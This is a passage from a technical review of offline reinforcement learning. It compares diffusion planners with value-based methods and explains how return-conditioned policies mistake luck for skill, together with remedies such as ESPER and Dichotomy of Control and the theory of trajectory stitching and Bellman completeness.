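- Planning only states and adding inverse dynamics was much better for the kitchen and AntMaze, but made little difference in Maze2D, where the actions are simple.
- Planning every few steps instead of every step helped in almost all cases, since the same number of planned states then reaches further ahead.
- A transformer beat the usual convolutional network on eight of nine tasks. One layer was too few for all but the simplest task, but adding more did not always help.

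Lu and colleagues measured these effects by changing one component of the best design at a time. This favours the design's existing components, because the rest of the design had been tuned to work with them.

### Planners and value-based methods compared

The large early leads over IQL in the mazes suggested that value-based methods cannot handle long tasks with rare rewards. More recent comparisons mostly contradict this. An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, compared a version of Diffusion Veteran with Diffusion-QL, a value-based method that resembles TD3+BC but has a diffusion model as its policy. Both used the same denoising schedule for actions, and the planner and the policy trained for a million steps each:

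| Tasks | Value-based policy | Planner | Combined while acting | Combined by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 81.4 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| Maze2D | 158.2 | 159.5 | 168.9 | 167.4 |
| Running | 88.8 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

The two approaches perform equally well in both kinds of maze, and the value-based policy is clearly better at running. Since a value-based method can score 158 in Maze2D, IQL's 47 was due to a weakness in IQL or its tuning, not in learned values generally. Planners seem to keep an advantage in the kitchen tasks. Lu and colleagues report 83.8 for Diffusion Veteran and at most 66.6 for diffusion policies trained with values, but they took the other methods' scores from earlier papers instead of running them under matched conditions.

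The last two columns combine the approaches at the point where the plan becomes an action. Several actions may lead to the planned state $g$, and an inverse dynamics model trained on the logs prefers whichever was most common there. An and Zhou reweight its choice:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s,g) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{value}}(a \mid s) \times \frac{\pi_{\text{inv}}(a \mid s,g)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s)},$$

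where $\pi_{\text{value}}$ is the value-based policy, $\pi_{\text{inv}}$ the inverse dynamics model and $\pi_{\text{clone}}$ a clone of the recorded behaviour. Suppose that two grips are equally likely to reach $g$, that the logs use the first one 80% of the time, and that the value-based policy uses it only 30% of the time. The weights are then $0.3 \times 0.8/0.8 = 0.3$ and $0.7 \times 0.2/0.2 = 0.7$, so the arm keeps its plan but usually chooses the second grip. The gains are real but uneven. Almost three-quarters of the fine-tuned version's improvement over the planner in AntMaze came from one of the four datasets.

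### Computing time per action

A diffusion planner runs its network dozens of times to choose each action, while a plain feedforward policy runs a smaller network once. Decision Diffuser used 100 denoising steps and took 1.26 seconds per action, so an episode of 1,000 steps would take 21 minutes. The Trajectory Transformer could also need several seconds per action. These times are much longer than the 0.02 seconds available to a robot controller that makes 50 decisions per second.

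The most common way to speed up planning is a warm start, which adds a little noise to the previous plan and denoises it again instead of starting from scratch. With 40 denoising steps, Decision Diffuser took 0.48 seconds and performed as well as before. With five steps, it took 0.06 seconds and lost somewhat less than 20% of its performance. *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (2025), which also reuses and refines earlier plans, reports 11 times as many decisions per second as Diffuser and 24.8 times as many as Decision Diffuser.

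These savings reduce the gap in speed but don't eliminate it. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Generative In-Context Meta-Learning of Robot Dynamics* (2026) found that diffusion models of robot motion were about a hundred times slower than other networks and needed a warm start with five steps to reach 0.04 seconds. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) turns a planner into a fast policy, which made more decisions per second on a laptop than any of the diffusion planners or diffusion policies tested. Because this policy acts without planning, there is no plan to inspect before the robot moves.

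Generating many plans takes little more time than generating a few, because a graphics processor handles them in parallel. *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters* (2025) measured 0.105 seconds to generate and check 100 plans and 0.123 seconds for 400. A single plan with gradient guidance took 0.387 seconds. Designers may therefore want to sample as many plans as possible and take the one with the best score.

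### Do planners avoid exploiting learned functions?

Chen and colleagues conjectured that sequence models need no pessimism because they never optimise against a learned function. That may hold for the Decision Transformer, but most planners do optimise against one. They differ in what the function is and how it was trained:

| Planner | What makes the plan better than average | Bootstrapped value function? |
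|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Transformer | Search over predicted rewards and returns | Only in AntMaze |
| Diffuser, running tasks | Gradient of a return predictor | No |
| Diffuser, mazes | Fixed start and goal | No |
| Decision Diffuser | Return label | No |
| Diffusion Veteran | Selection by a critic | No |
| DPDP | Selection by a critic, then a value-based policy | Yes |

Training on recorded returns avoids the feedback that makes bootstrapped values diverge, but a return predictor can still be wrong about plans unlike those in the logs. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, show that Diffuser's gradient is wrong even when its predictor has learned its task perfectly. Diffuser aims to sample plans in proportion to $p(\tau)\,e^{J(\tau)}$. At noise level $i$, this requires the gradient of

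$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{J(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^i\big],$$

but a network trained with squared error learns $\mathbb{E}[J(\tau^0) \mid \tau^i]$, which is never larger. If a noisy plan is equally likely to turn into one with a return of 0 or one with a return of 4, the network's answer is 2 and the correct quantity is about 3.3. The slopes differ as well, so the guidance pushes plans in slightly wrong directions. For some noisy plans, the error grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of values in the plan, which makes long plans for complicated robots the most exposed.

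In the mazes, the visible result was plans that went through walls. To correct this, Lee and Choi find the recorded trajectories most similar to the current plan at each denoising step, then remove any part of the plan that doesn't lie along the main directions in which those trajectories vary. This raised Diffuser's average in Maze2D from 119.5 to 136.3. A two-level planner in AntMaze improved from 55.3 to 86.7, but that comparison may overstate the benefit, because the unmodified planner's score may have been low. In the large maze with varied starts and goals, Lee and Choi report 46.0 for it, while Lu and colleagues report 83.6 for the same planner, slightly more than the 82.0 it reached with the correction.

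Selection has no gradient to follow off the data, so it might seem safer. Balim, Li and Du (2025) tested this in *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making*. The task was to swing a pendulum upright without exceeding a speed limit, and learned models of reward and cost chose among the sampled plans. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts:

| Plans sampled | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
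|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 62 | 89 | 91 | 88 | 74 | 66 |
| Planner with dynamics correction | 69 | 84 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 91 |

Sampling more plans improved the planner up to eight samples and hurt it beyond that. With 64 samples, the planner was barely better than with one. Balim and colleagues attribute the decline to plans that promise a high return but are physically impossible. Even rare plans of this kind can do damage. If 1% of plans are impossible but look better than any feasible one, a batch of 8 contains at least one of them 8% of the time, and a batch of 64 does 47% of the time.

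Planners can therefore exploit learned functions too, and sampling from a model of the data only limits how fast the problem grows. Decision Diffuser is the most plausible exception. Ajay and colleagues argue that a return label is safer than guidance from a Q-function, which may overrate unfamiliar actions. But values of $\omega$ above 1 push the plan further than the label alone would, and the paper doesn't test whether this takes plans outside the data.

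The correction in the second row of the table deals with the impossible plans directly by adding another diffusion model, trained only to predict which states follow from given actions. At every denoising step, this model first adjusts the planned states to fit the planned actions, and the planner then adjusts both. The dynamics model can learn from data from unskilled behavior that would make a planner worse. In a simulated pick-and-place task, adding 10,000 trajectories of random actions to the dynamics model's training data raised the success rate from 75% to 86%.

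However, the dynamics model's training data have to cover the movements that the planner proposes. When Balim and colleagues paired a planner trained on Hopper medium-expert data with a dynamics model trained on medium-replay data, which lack the expert's fast movements, the score was 70.3. Training both models on medium-replay data gave 98.2. Selecting among plans also became harmful again when the robot changed. With one of Walker2d's ankles weakened, the corrected planner's score fell from 77.6 to 58.6 with a single plan, and to 51.0 when it picked the most promising of many.

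## Why return conditioning mistakes luck for skill

A trajectory gets the same return label whether its high return came from a good decision or good luck. Suppose the robot arm's operator sometimes pinched the cup by its rim, a grip that usually slips. The few logs where the grip held are labeled 1, so a return-conditioned policy learns to associate pinching the rim with success. More data of the same kind doesn't correct this, because even a perfectly trained policy makes the same mistake.

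### What perfect training produces

With unlimited data and a network that can fit any function, supervised training recovers the probability of each action given the state and the return $g$ that followed. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, rewrite this probability with Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)}.$$

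Here $P_\beta(g\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the behaviour policy goes on to earn exactly $g$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The trained policy therefore multiplies the recorded frequency of each action by the probability of earning the requested return after that action. The denominator makes the results add up to 1.

A value-based method would pick the action with the highest average return, but this formula does not use average returns. It does not penalize an action for ruining most attempts if the action produces the requested return often enough. An action that is common in the data also keeps much of its advantage over a rare one.

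### A gamble that looks like a safe bet

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a one-step gambling game. The behaviour policy picks each of three actions a third of the time, and the two outcomes of each gamble are equally likely:

| Action | Return | Average | Chosen when the target is 1 | Chosen when the target is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 5 or −15 | −5 | never | always |
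| Small gamble | 1 or −6 | −2.5 | 1/3 of the time | never |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 | 2/3 of the time | never |

For a target of 1, the weights before normalising are $\tfrac13 \times 0 = 0$ for the large gamble, $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac16$ for the small one and $\tfrac13 \times 1 = \tfrac13$ for the safe action. The policy still gambles a third of the time and averages

$$\tfrac13 \times (-2.5) + \tfrac23 \times 1 \approx -0.17,$$

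although the safe action guarantees the 1 that the user requested. A target of 5 is worse. Only the large gamble ever paid 5, so the policy always takes it and averages −5, which is less than the −2.17 that the random behaviour policy earned.

The usual benchmarks don't reveal this problem because the D4RL running tasks and Atari games are almost deterministic. Paster and colleagues point out that driving and conversation are not deterministic. Missing information also counts as randomness. If the arm's camera can't distinguish a wet cup from a dry one, whether a grip holds is a matter of luck for the policy.

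### When no target helps

Lowering the target return sometimes fixes the problem. If one action always earns 0.9 and another earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, a target of 1 always selects the gamble, but a target of 0.9 selects the sure thing. In the gambling game, no target fixes the problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that this can also happen when the only outcomes are success and failure.

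In their example, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data. A bad action makes up the other 90% and succeeds 10% of the time. With a target return of 1, the policy weights each action by its share of the data times its success rate, which gives $0.1 \times 0.9$ for the good action and $0.9 \times 0.1$ for the bad one. Both are 0.09, so the policy chooses each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts instead of the possible 90%. With a target of 0, the only other return in the data, it chooses the bad action 99% of the time. Filtered BC has the same weakness, since half of the successful trajectories contain the bad action. With enough data, a value-based method would estimate success rates close to 0.9 and 0.1 and choose the good action.

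Still, 50% is much better than the behaviour policy's 18%. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this is no accident. When the outcome is success or failure, the formula becomes $\pi_+(a\mid s) = \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)/V(s)$, where $Q$ is the chance of success after a particular action and $V$ is the overall chance. This policy is never worse than the behaviour policy, even in a random environment, and its relative improvement satisfies

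$$\frac{V_{+}(s)-V(s)}{V(s)} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2,$$

with both statistics taken over the behaviour policy's actions. In the example the standard deviation is 0.24 and the mean is 0.18, which gives 1.78. The success rate does rise by 178%, from 18% to 50%.

The improvement is tiny when the actions succeed at similar rates. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning on success raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. Russo therefore describes the method as overly cautious. The right-hand side of the inequality also equals a standard measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one, so a developer could predict the improvement without running the new policy. That would be valuable offline, but the equality assumes exact training, and it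 is not yet known how well this prediction works for large trained models.

The guarantee no longer holds when "success" means a return above a chosen threshold. Russo gives an example with 100 equally common actions. One has returns clustered around 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the good action succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile one 30%, so conditioning helps. At a threshold of 0.99, those rates fall to about 1.5% and 6%. Conditioning then makes the good action less likely, and the policy becomes worse than the data. Moderately high thresholds worked best.

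One way to keep the guarantee with ordinary returns is to rescale them to between 0 and 1 and label each trajectory a success with that probability. In the gambling game, rescaling −15 to 0 and 5 to 1 would raise the average from −2.17 to −1.69. This improvement is safe but small. A target of 1 gained more, but a target of 5 did harm.

### How much randomness is acceptable

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a general bound on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target. For rewards between 0 and 1 and unlimited data,

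$$\mathbb{E}[g(s_1)] - J(\pi_g) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

The left side is the average target return minus the average return achieved. On the right:

- $\epsilon$ measures randomness. In every state and for every action, the reward and next state match a fixed prediction except with probability at most $\epsilon$. The starting state may be as random as it likes.
- $\alpha$ is the return coverage, the lowest probability, over all starting states, that the behaviour policy earns exactly the target return.
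- $H$ is the number of steps.

The theorem also assumes that the target falls by each reward received, as a Decision Transformer's does.

With 10 steps, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and coverage $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortfall is at most $0.001 \times 12 \times 100 = 1.2$, out of a maximum return of 10. With 100 steps, the bound is 120, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum return. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.001 makes the bound uninformative even for 10 steps.

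The ratio $\epsilon/\alpha$ matters because rare returns may be due to luck. If one trajectory in 1,000 reached the target, and random events that could have caused this are about as common, then luck may account for most of the successes. Even in a nearly deterministic environment, the policy can miss its target if the user asks for a rare enough return. The simplest example has a single action, which earns 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise 0. A target of 1 has coverage $\epsilon$, so the ratio is 1, and the policy falls short of its target by $1-\epsilon$ on average. The bound is therefore tight up to a constant factor.

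Return conditioning recovers the optimal policy when three conditions hold: the environment is deterministic apart from its starting state, the coverage of the target return is above zero, and the target equals the best achievable return from each starting state. The last condition requires the user to know those best returns in advance. The result also assumes unlimited data, and even a deterministic task can need an enormous number of trajectories.

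Value-based methods don't need a nearly deterministic environment or a well-chosen target return. In the theory that Brandfonbrener and colleagues use for comparison, the data must instead cover what an optimal policy would do, and the value network must be able to represent the result of every Bellman update. The second condition is hard to check for a real network. Supervised learning avoids it because it only has to fit the recorded actions.

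### Taking luck out of the label

The obvious repair is to replace the return with a label that luck cannot affect. Paster and colleagues prove exactly when such a label works. Given enough data, a policy reliably achieves a goal $z$ that appears in the data if and only if

$$p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},z) = p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Knowing that a trajectory achieved the goal must not make the next state easier to predict. Returns in the gambling game fail this test, because a return of 1 after the small gamble shows that the gamble was won.

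Their method, ESPER, builds labels that pass the test in three stages. First, a network assigns each trajectory to a cluster $I$ while a second network uses the cluster to help predict the next state. The first network minimises

$$-\beta_{\text{act}}\log p(a_t\mid s_t,I)\;+\;\beta_{\text{adv}}\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t,I).$$

The second term rewards clusters that make the next state harder to predict, which removes information about luck. Alone, this term would allow a single cluster, so the first term rewards clusters that help predict the actions. The second stage computes the average return in each cluster, and the third trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy with these averages as labels. In the gambling game, the natural clusters are the three actions, labeled −5, −2.5 and 1, so a target of 1 now selects only the safe action.

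Besides the gambling game, Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on Connect Four and on 2048, where the player earned 1 for building a tile worth 128. The Connect Four opponent had a weakness: 20% of the time, it would not play in the rightmost column. Part of the training data came from a player who always dropped pieces there, and who won whenever the opponent failed to block. The best possible average is at most 1 in each task:

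| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are the best results over the targets tried, averaged over three training runs. The paper's text gives a much lower figure for the Decision Transformer on Connect Four, at most 0.2. On 2048, training on all five million steps instead of 5% of them did not help the Decision Transformer, as the theory predicts, while ESPER came closer to its targets. The size of the gap may depend on the dataset, since Decision Transformer variants scored 0.93 on 2048 in the later comparison described above.

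CQL solved the gambling game but did worse than ESPER on the other two games, so a method that handles randomness correctly in theory doesn't always perform best in practice. But ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, its adversarial training is sensitive to hyperparameters, and its clusters can differ between training runs.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) adds two objections to ESPER. ESPER removes luck in the state transitions but not in the rewards, and two of its clusters can have the same average return despite very different behaviour, such as going left or right around an obstacle.

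Their own method conditions the policy on a learned summary $z$ of the future instead of a return. Training allows $z$ to contain information about later actions but penalises any information about chance events, with the aim of satisfying

$$\text{MI}(r_t;z\mid \tau_{<t},s_t,a_t)=0,\qquad \text{MI}(s_{t+1};z\mid \tau_{<t},s_t,a_t)=0.$$

MI is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help to predict the other, and $\tau_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. A separate network $V(z)$ learns the average return that went with each summary. When the policy runs, the method samples many summaries, picks the one with the highest $V(z)$ and acts on it, so the user doesn't need to set a target. Yang and colleagues prove that if the constraints hold exactly and the networks make no errors, $V(z)$ equals the average return the policy will get.

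On the two-action problem with 1,000 samples, Dichotomy of Control was close to optimal, while return conditioning and filtered behavior cloning still picked each action about half the time, as the formula predicts. On FrozenLake, a grid in which the walker sometimes slips sideways, all the methods did about equally well when 30% of the recorded actions were random. At 70%, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain behavior cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. Dichotomy of Control also helped on simulated robots with noisy actions.

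Both remedies bring back value estimation, which return conditioning was supposed to avoid. ESPER's labels are estimates of average return, and Dichotomy of Control ranks its options with a learned value function. Both learn from recorded returns, however, so neither uses bootstrapping.

### When the luck is a weak opponent

An opponent's mistakes can inflate a return just as chance can. A chess move that loses to any competent reply may have a good record against beginners. Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, show that averaging returns does not solve this problem. In their one-move game, either action can return 6 if the opponent blunders. Against best play, the first action earns 0 and the second earns 1, but the first has the higher average against the random opponent in the data. A Decision Transformer with a target of 6 treats both actions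 as good, and a policy trained on average returns chooses the first, even though it is worse against best play.

Their method relabels each action with the return it would earn if the opponent replied as well as possible and the player then made the best of the situation:

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\min_{\bar a}\Big[r+\max_{a'}\tilde Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $\bar a$ is the opponent's reply, and the minimum and maximum range only over recorded actions. Two networks approximate them with the same kind of asymmetric squared error as IQL. This remedy reintroduces bootstrapping, but only to produce labels.

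On Connect Four, with a mixture of nearly random and nearly perfect games as training data, the average results against opponents of different strengths were as follows (1 is a win and −1 a loss):

| Opponent's share of perfect moves | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0.18 | −0.28 | −0.57 | −1.00 |
| ESPER | 0.44 | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.98 |
| Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −1.00 |

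Worst-case labels helped most against fairly strong opponents. Against perfect play, every method lost almost every game, even though the learned player moved first and the first player can force a win. Worst-case labels can be too pessimistic. Against an opponent that played randomly half the time, a less extreme setting worked better than the one closest to a true worst case, because a player that assumes perfect replies passes up opportunities.

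The method assumes that the game itself involves no chance. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) gives an example where this assumption fails. Two of the player's three actions always earn 8. After the opponent's best reply, the third leads with probability 0.9 to a state where the player can earn 5, and with probability 0.1 to one where the player can earn 15, so its expected value is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 15 = 6$. The worst-case method is meant to guard against mistaking a weak opponent's errors for good play, but it takes its maximum over the random next state as well as over the player's next action, so it counts the rare 15 as if the player could choose it.

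The correction trains a separate network to average over the next states before the maximum and minimum are applied. It had the best worst-case returns across five small games, but the games were artificial and their training data included every possible trajectory.

### The same optimism in planners

Planners are vulnerable for the same reason. A search for high-return trajectories favours lucky outcomes from the environment as well as good actions.

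Yang and colleagues use an example in which one action earns 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 10. The first action, a gamble, is worth 1 on average. Suppose a beam search like the Trajectory Transformer's samples 50 outcomes of the gamble. There is a 39% chance that at least one contains the 100, and if so, that plan scores highest and the planner chooses the gamble. With 500 samples, the chance is 99%. A more thorough search is therefore more likely to choose the wrong action, even if the model's predictions are perfect.

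Diffusion planners that sample plans in proportion to $p(\tau)\,e^{J(\tau)}$ behave similarly. If both actions are equally common in the data and the returns are divided by 10, the gamble's total weight is $0.01 \times e^{10} + 0.99 \approx 221$ and the safe action's is $e^{1} \approx 2.7$. About 99% of the plans would begin with the gamble. Planners that use a return label, such as Decision Diffuser, have the same problem because they condition on return directly.

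Replanning after each step helps only if a bad outcome is reversible. A robot that has dropped a cup can plan again, but the cup may already be broken. It is better to sample several next states for each action and average their predicted returns before comparing actions, though this takes many more predictions. Villaflor and colleagues (2022) instead proposed using a learned code to separate possible futures. Yang and colleagues object that the code can still contain information about chance events, so choosing a favourable code may again mean counting on luck.

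### Retraining on the policy's own data

The online versions of these methods retrain on trajectories from their latest policy. Repeated retraining might remove the effect of luck, since a policy that gambles will also produce trajectories in which the gambles fail, but this depends on which trajectories the method trains on.

In the simplest version, each round keeps only the latest policy's successes. In the example with the rare good action, every round multiplies the ratio of good to bad actions by 9, so the probability of the good action rises from 0.1 to 0.5, then 0.9, then 0.988. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of problems that includes random environments, repeating this update converges to the best policy that uses only the initial policy's actions. This settles a question Russo had left open.

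Convergence can be slow. For one-step problems, the number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best return grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but with a constant that grows without limit as the best two actions' returns get closer. In the example with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, the policy would need 230 rounds to choose the better action 99% of the time. For longer problems with discounting, the bound is a power of $1/\varepsilon$ that depends on the problem. The result also requires exact updates, and an action that the initial policy never takes will never be taken later.

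Upside-down reinforcement learning differs in that it also trains on trajectories that missed their target, relabelled with the return they earned. This makes much better use of the data, but the policy can keep imitating actions that succeeded by luck. Suppose a learner in the gambling game targets a return of 1 in 80% of its trials and −6 in the other 20%. Only the small gamble can produce −6, so the learner always takes it in those trials, and half the time it earns 1 instead. Relabelling turns these lucky trials into training examples for a target of 1. The policy for that target then converges to taking the small gamble a quarter of the time. Without the relabelled trials, that share would shrink towards zero.

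*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* analyses the relabelling version, assuming finitely many states and actions and unlimited samples. The method converges to an optimal policy in deterministic environments and remains near-optimal in nearly deterministic ones after any fixed number of training rounds. The paper extends the near-optimality result to endless retraining under extra conditions, such as the optimal policy being unique where it matters. From the second round onwards, a tiny change in the environment can still make the probabilities of individual actions jump, but the policy's overall success rate barely changes.

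The paper gives examples of environments with more randomness in which an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities produces a large change in how often the policy reaches its goals. This is a concern for real robots, because nobody knows their transition probabilities exactly and wear slowly alters them. Mixing a little random action into each new policy removes the need for the extra conditions in the near-optimality result for endless retraining, but the result still holds only close to deterministic environments.

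Many implementations train mostly on high-return trajectories, which can help or hurt. If the only returns are 0 and 1 and every label covers the rest of the trajectory, the training data gradually fill with trajectories in which the learner was conditioned on a return of 1 and achieved it, and the method becomes the simpler version that converges. But if high returns are rare even for good play, and attempts to reach them often end badly, training mostly on high-return trajectories can steer the learner away from moderate returns that it could get reliably.

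All of these convergence results assume that one can run the latest policy in the environment and record the results. A fixed set of logs supports only the first round. Continuing offline would require estimating how well the new policy's actions turn out without trying them, as a value function does.

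## Combining parts of different trajectories

A return-conditioned policy can also fail in a deterministic environment. The best plan may combine the start of one trajectory with the end of another, and a method that scores each trajectory by its total return can miss it. Researchers call this combination stitching, and it is much of the appeal of offline reinforcement learning over imitation. Levine and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that learns to cook onions and carrots together from records of two different soups.

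### A plan that no log contains

Suppose the robot arm's logs contain only three kinds of trajectory. In state A the cup is on the table, and in state M the arm holds it above the shelf. Sliding the cup onto a nearby tray earns half the full reward.

| Share of logs | What happens | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | From A, the arm lifts the cup to M, then drops it | 0 |
| 1/4 | From A, the arm slides the cup onto the tray | 0.5 |
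| 1/2 | A person hands the arm the cup, and the arm moves to M and puts the cup on the shelf | 1 |

The best plan from A is to lift the cup to M and then put it on the shelf. A value-based method finds this plan in two updates. It learns from the logs in the last row that placing the cup at M has a value of 1. The Bellman update then sets the value of lifting the cup at A to the reward for lifting (0) plus the best value at M (1). Sliding is worth 0.5, so the arm lifts the cup, even though every recorded lift from A ended with the cup on the floor.

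No training trajectory from A has a return above 0.5. With a target of 0.5, a return-conditioned policy slides the cup onto the tray. With a target of 1, the formula for a perfectly trained policy divides zero by zero, so the training data don't determine the network's output. With a target of 0, the policy lifts the cup, but the target is still 0 at M, so it drops the cup there, as in the logs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyse a very similar example. The policy could reach the goal if its target were 0 at the start and 1 at M, but the usual rule of subtracting the rewards received from the target never makes that change. Conditioning on the history makes the problem worse, because a Decision Transformer's input shows that the arm came from A, and every log with that history ended in a drop.

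The Decision Transformer did join two walks in the earlier example of shortest paths. But there, only one recorded move led away from the starting node, so the model reached the crossing simply by copying the data. To test this difference, Brandfonbrener and colleagues had policies steer a point around a wall. In an easy dataset, every trajectory from the start moved upwards, and other trajectories led from the left side to the goal. The plain network from *RvS* did almost as well as the value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. The harder dataset added trajectories that went right from the start. The plain network then did no better than filtered cloning, which suggests that its earlier success came from habit and not from the target return. (TD3+BC struggled on the harder data too.)

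### Why more data of the same kind does not help

If the owner recorded another million attempts from the same sources, they would all be of the same three kinds. Whatever controls the arm when it starts from A always drops the cup at M, so no recorded attempt would ever start at A and earn 1.

A plain clone that sees only the current state actually does better here than the return-conditioned policy. Two-thirds of the logs that pass through M go on to place the cup. Starting from A, the clone lifts the cup half the time and then places it two-thirds of the time, so it averages

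$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5 \approx 0.58,$$

compared with 0.5 for return conditioning with the best target in the data.

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) generalises this observation. When several policies produced the data, a policy cloned from the mixture visits each state as often, on average, as the logged trajectories do, but it connects states that no single logged trajectory connects. A policy that learns which outcomes follow which states therefore faces state-outcome combinations absent from its training data when it has to stitch trajectories together, even if that data is unlimited.

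*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that this failure affects every return-conditioned method that sees only the current state, whatever network it uses. For any such method, there is a deterministic task on which it falls at least 0.5 short of the best return, even though the data include every action in every state. The proof uses two tasks with different rewards whose logs yield the same set of states, returns-to-go and actions. The learner can't tell the tasks apart, so it must fail on at least one. A Decision Transformer with a longer context can recover the individual rewards by subtracting successive returns-to-go, so it needs a separate proof. That proof assumes that when the model faces an unfamiliar history, it mixes the behaviours in its training data, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

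### When the data needed grow exponentially

Logs that contain the best plan may still be of little use if that plan is extremely rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with four states and two actions, where the only randomness is in the behaviour policy's choices. The first action leads to a good branch or a poor one. On the good branch, the right action gives a reward of 1 and can be repeated, but the behaviour policy chooses it only 10% of the time. On the poor branch, the right action gives a reward of 0.5, and the behaviour policy chooses it half the time. A wrong action on either branch ends the rewards.

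A run of $k$ rewards on the good branch has probability $0.1^k$. Reaching the same total on the poor branch takes $2k$ rewards, with the higher probability $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. For a total of 5, the poor branch is about 98 times as likely, so a policy with a target of 5 almost always takes that branch.

The poor branch can earn up to $H/2$, where $H$ is the number of steps, so only a target above $H/2$ rules it out. The probability that a trajectory earns more than $H/2$ is at most about $10^{-H/2}$, so the learner needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ trajectories to get even one that does. With 20 steps, that is ten billion. A value-based method needs only enough examples of each transition, since it can calculate what repeating the good action would earn without data containing a long run of it.

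That behaviour policy was designed to be difficult, but a milder version of the problem is easy to produce. In another of their experiments, a point wandered at random, with a drift towards one corner, and earned 1 for each step in a central goal region and −1 for each step in a ring around it. Most walks that reached the goal spent longer in the ring, so few if any had a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, they did well, though not as well as IQL.

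### What value-based methods assume

Value-based methods can stitch, but their guarantees rest on the condition about Bellman updates mentioned earlier. To state it exactly, let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of value functions that a network can represent, and let $\mathcal{B}Q$ be the result of applying a Bellman update to $Q$ in every state. The set is Bellman complete if

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{F}}\;\min_{Q'\in\mathcal{F}}\;\lVert Q' - \mathcal{B}Q\rVert = 0,$$

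which means that updating any function in the set gives another function in the set. This is stronger than requiring the set to contain the correct answer, $Q^*$.

The earlier example of divergence, in which the two states have values $w$ and $2w$, shows the difference. The set contains the correct values, given by $w=0$. But if the second state ends the episode, updating the pair (1, 2) with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives (1.98, 0), which no $w$ can produce. The learner has to approximate this pair, and the next update starts from the inexact values.

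A larger network doesn't necessarily help, because it must also be able to represent the Bellman update of every additional function it can represent. Zhou and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which $Q^*$ is simple but the rewards vary irregularly from state to state. If training starts with $Q=0$, the first update gives the reward function, so the network has to represent all the irregularities before it reaches the simple $Q^*$. In a network with one hidden layer, the number of units must grow in proportion to the number of states. A return-conditioned policy for the same tasks needs only a fixed number of units, because it never has to represent the rewards. However, it succeeds only if the data contain an optimal trajectory, so the comparison doesn't cover cases that require stitching.

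Value-based methods often work without Bellman completeness, but they lose the guarantee that depends on it. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier results in which learning takes an exponential number of samples even though the set of candidate value functions contains $Q^*$. Each family of methods therefore has its own exponential worst case. The rates at which error falls with more data don't clearly favour either family. In the bounds that Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare, halving the error takes 16 times as much data for return conditioning and 32 times as much for the practical version of a value-based algorithm, though both rates might be improvable.

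### Stitching as generalisation

The word "stitching" covers several abilities, and Ghugare and colleagues separate three of them: finding good routes that are rare in the data, improving repeatedly on the policy that produced the data, and connecting a state to an outcome that never followed it in any log. They study the last, which they treat as a form of generalisation. If $f(s,g)$ is a policy's success at reaching goal $g$ from state $s$, they measure

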